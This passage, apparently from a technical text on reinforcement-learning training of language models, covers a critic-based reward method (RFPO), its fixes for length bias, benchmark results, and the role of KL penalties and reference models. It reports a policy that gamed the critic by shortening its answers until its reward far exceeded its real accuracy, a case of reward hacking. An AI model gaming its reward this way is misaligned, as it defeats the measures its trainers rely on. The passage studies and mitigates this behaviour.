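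The critic gave longer responses lower scores. Wrong answers tend to be longer, but length and score still had a correlation of −0.43 among responses to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong. A policy trained on the critic's raw predictions increased its reward by shortening its responses, which became 73% shorter within 100 steps. Its rewards rose far above its true accuracy, and validation accuracy fell by 17 points.

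To fix this, the team used 512 checked responses to estimate how the score changes with length, separately among correct and wrong answers, and subtracted that trend. They then replaced the corrected score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising a score further above the threshold does not increase the reward. The resulting scores agreed with the checker on 93.4% of the same 512 responses.

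The threshold was essential. A run that corrected for length but kept the continuous score peaked at 29.2% on AIME 2026, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO, and then declined as its responses grew longer. With both the length correction and the threshold, three runs stayed stable for more than 300 training steps. The table gives results for one of them after 300 steps.

| Version | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2023 | GPQA, science | Average |
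|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.7 | 21.0 | 71.4 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| PPO with checked answers | 25.2 | 21.7 | 73.6 | 46.6 | 41.8 |
| RFPO | 25.4 | 21.7 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

RFPO came close to PPO, but PPO improved the average by only 1.8 points, so this is not a demanding test of the reward. By step 300, the share of responses the frozen critic accepted was 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 points at the start, which is a sign of mild over-optimization.

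A critic can also score a response before it is finished. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half the responses, RFPO averaged 47.6% in validation and used 264 GPU-hours, while PPO averaged 46.6% and used 327. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no responses finished, and the critic's predictions became unreliable. Training at this limit lowered validation accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

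### Without the reference model

Removing the reference model saves only about 5% of the memory in the earlier count. The main reason to drop it is to let the policy change more. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with verifiable rewards, and that many training programs for reasoning turn them off. DAPO, for example, omits the penalty because a model learning long reasoning has to change a great deal anyway.

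Some reasoning recipes keep the KL penalty. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA for very long training runs, uses it for stability. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, however, the penalty can dominate the loss and stop further progress, so ProRL occasionally replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. Lanchantin and colleagues also found a problem with fixed reference models in online DPO, where they increased the risk that responses to mathematics problems would become extremely short.

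The policy may also stay fairly close to its starting point without a penalty. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task. Reinforcement learning led to a smaller KL divergence from the starting model and preserved more of its earlier abilities. This is because on-policy training adjusts the probabilities of responses the model already writes, while supervised examples can include responses it would rarely write.

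The necessary change to the policy can be small. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time, the closest policy that always solves it drops the wrong answers and makes each correct one four times as likely. The KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Once every answer is correct, the rewards are all equal and no longer push the policy further. Real training can move the policy further than this minimum, and Shah and colleagues found that asynchronous runs without a KL penalty can be unstable.

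With a learned reward model, training has no such stopping point. One response nearly always scores higher than another, so without a KL penalty, training keeps pushing the policy toward the highest scores, however far that takes it from its starting point. Ahmadian and colleagues removed many other parts of PPO but kept the penalty, which they called crucial because optimizing a reward model without it makes the text less coherent.

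Early stopping could replace the KL penalty, since the two had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the trainer then needs human judgments or another independent measure of quality to decide when to stop.
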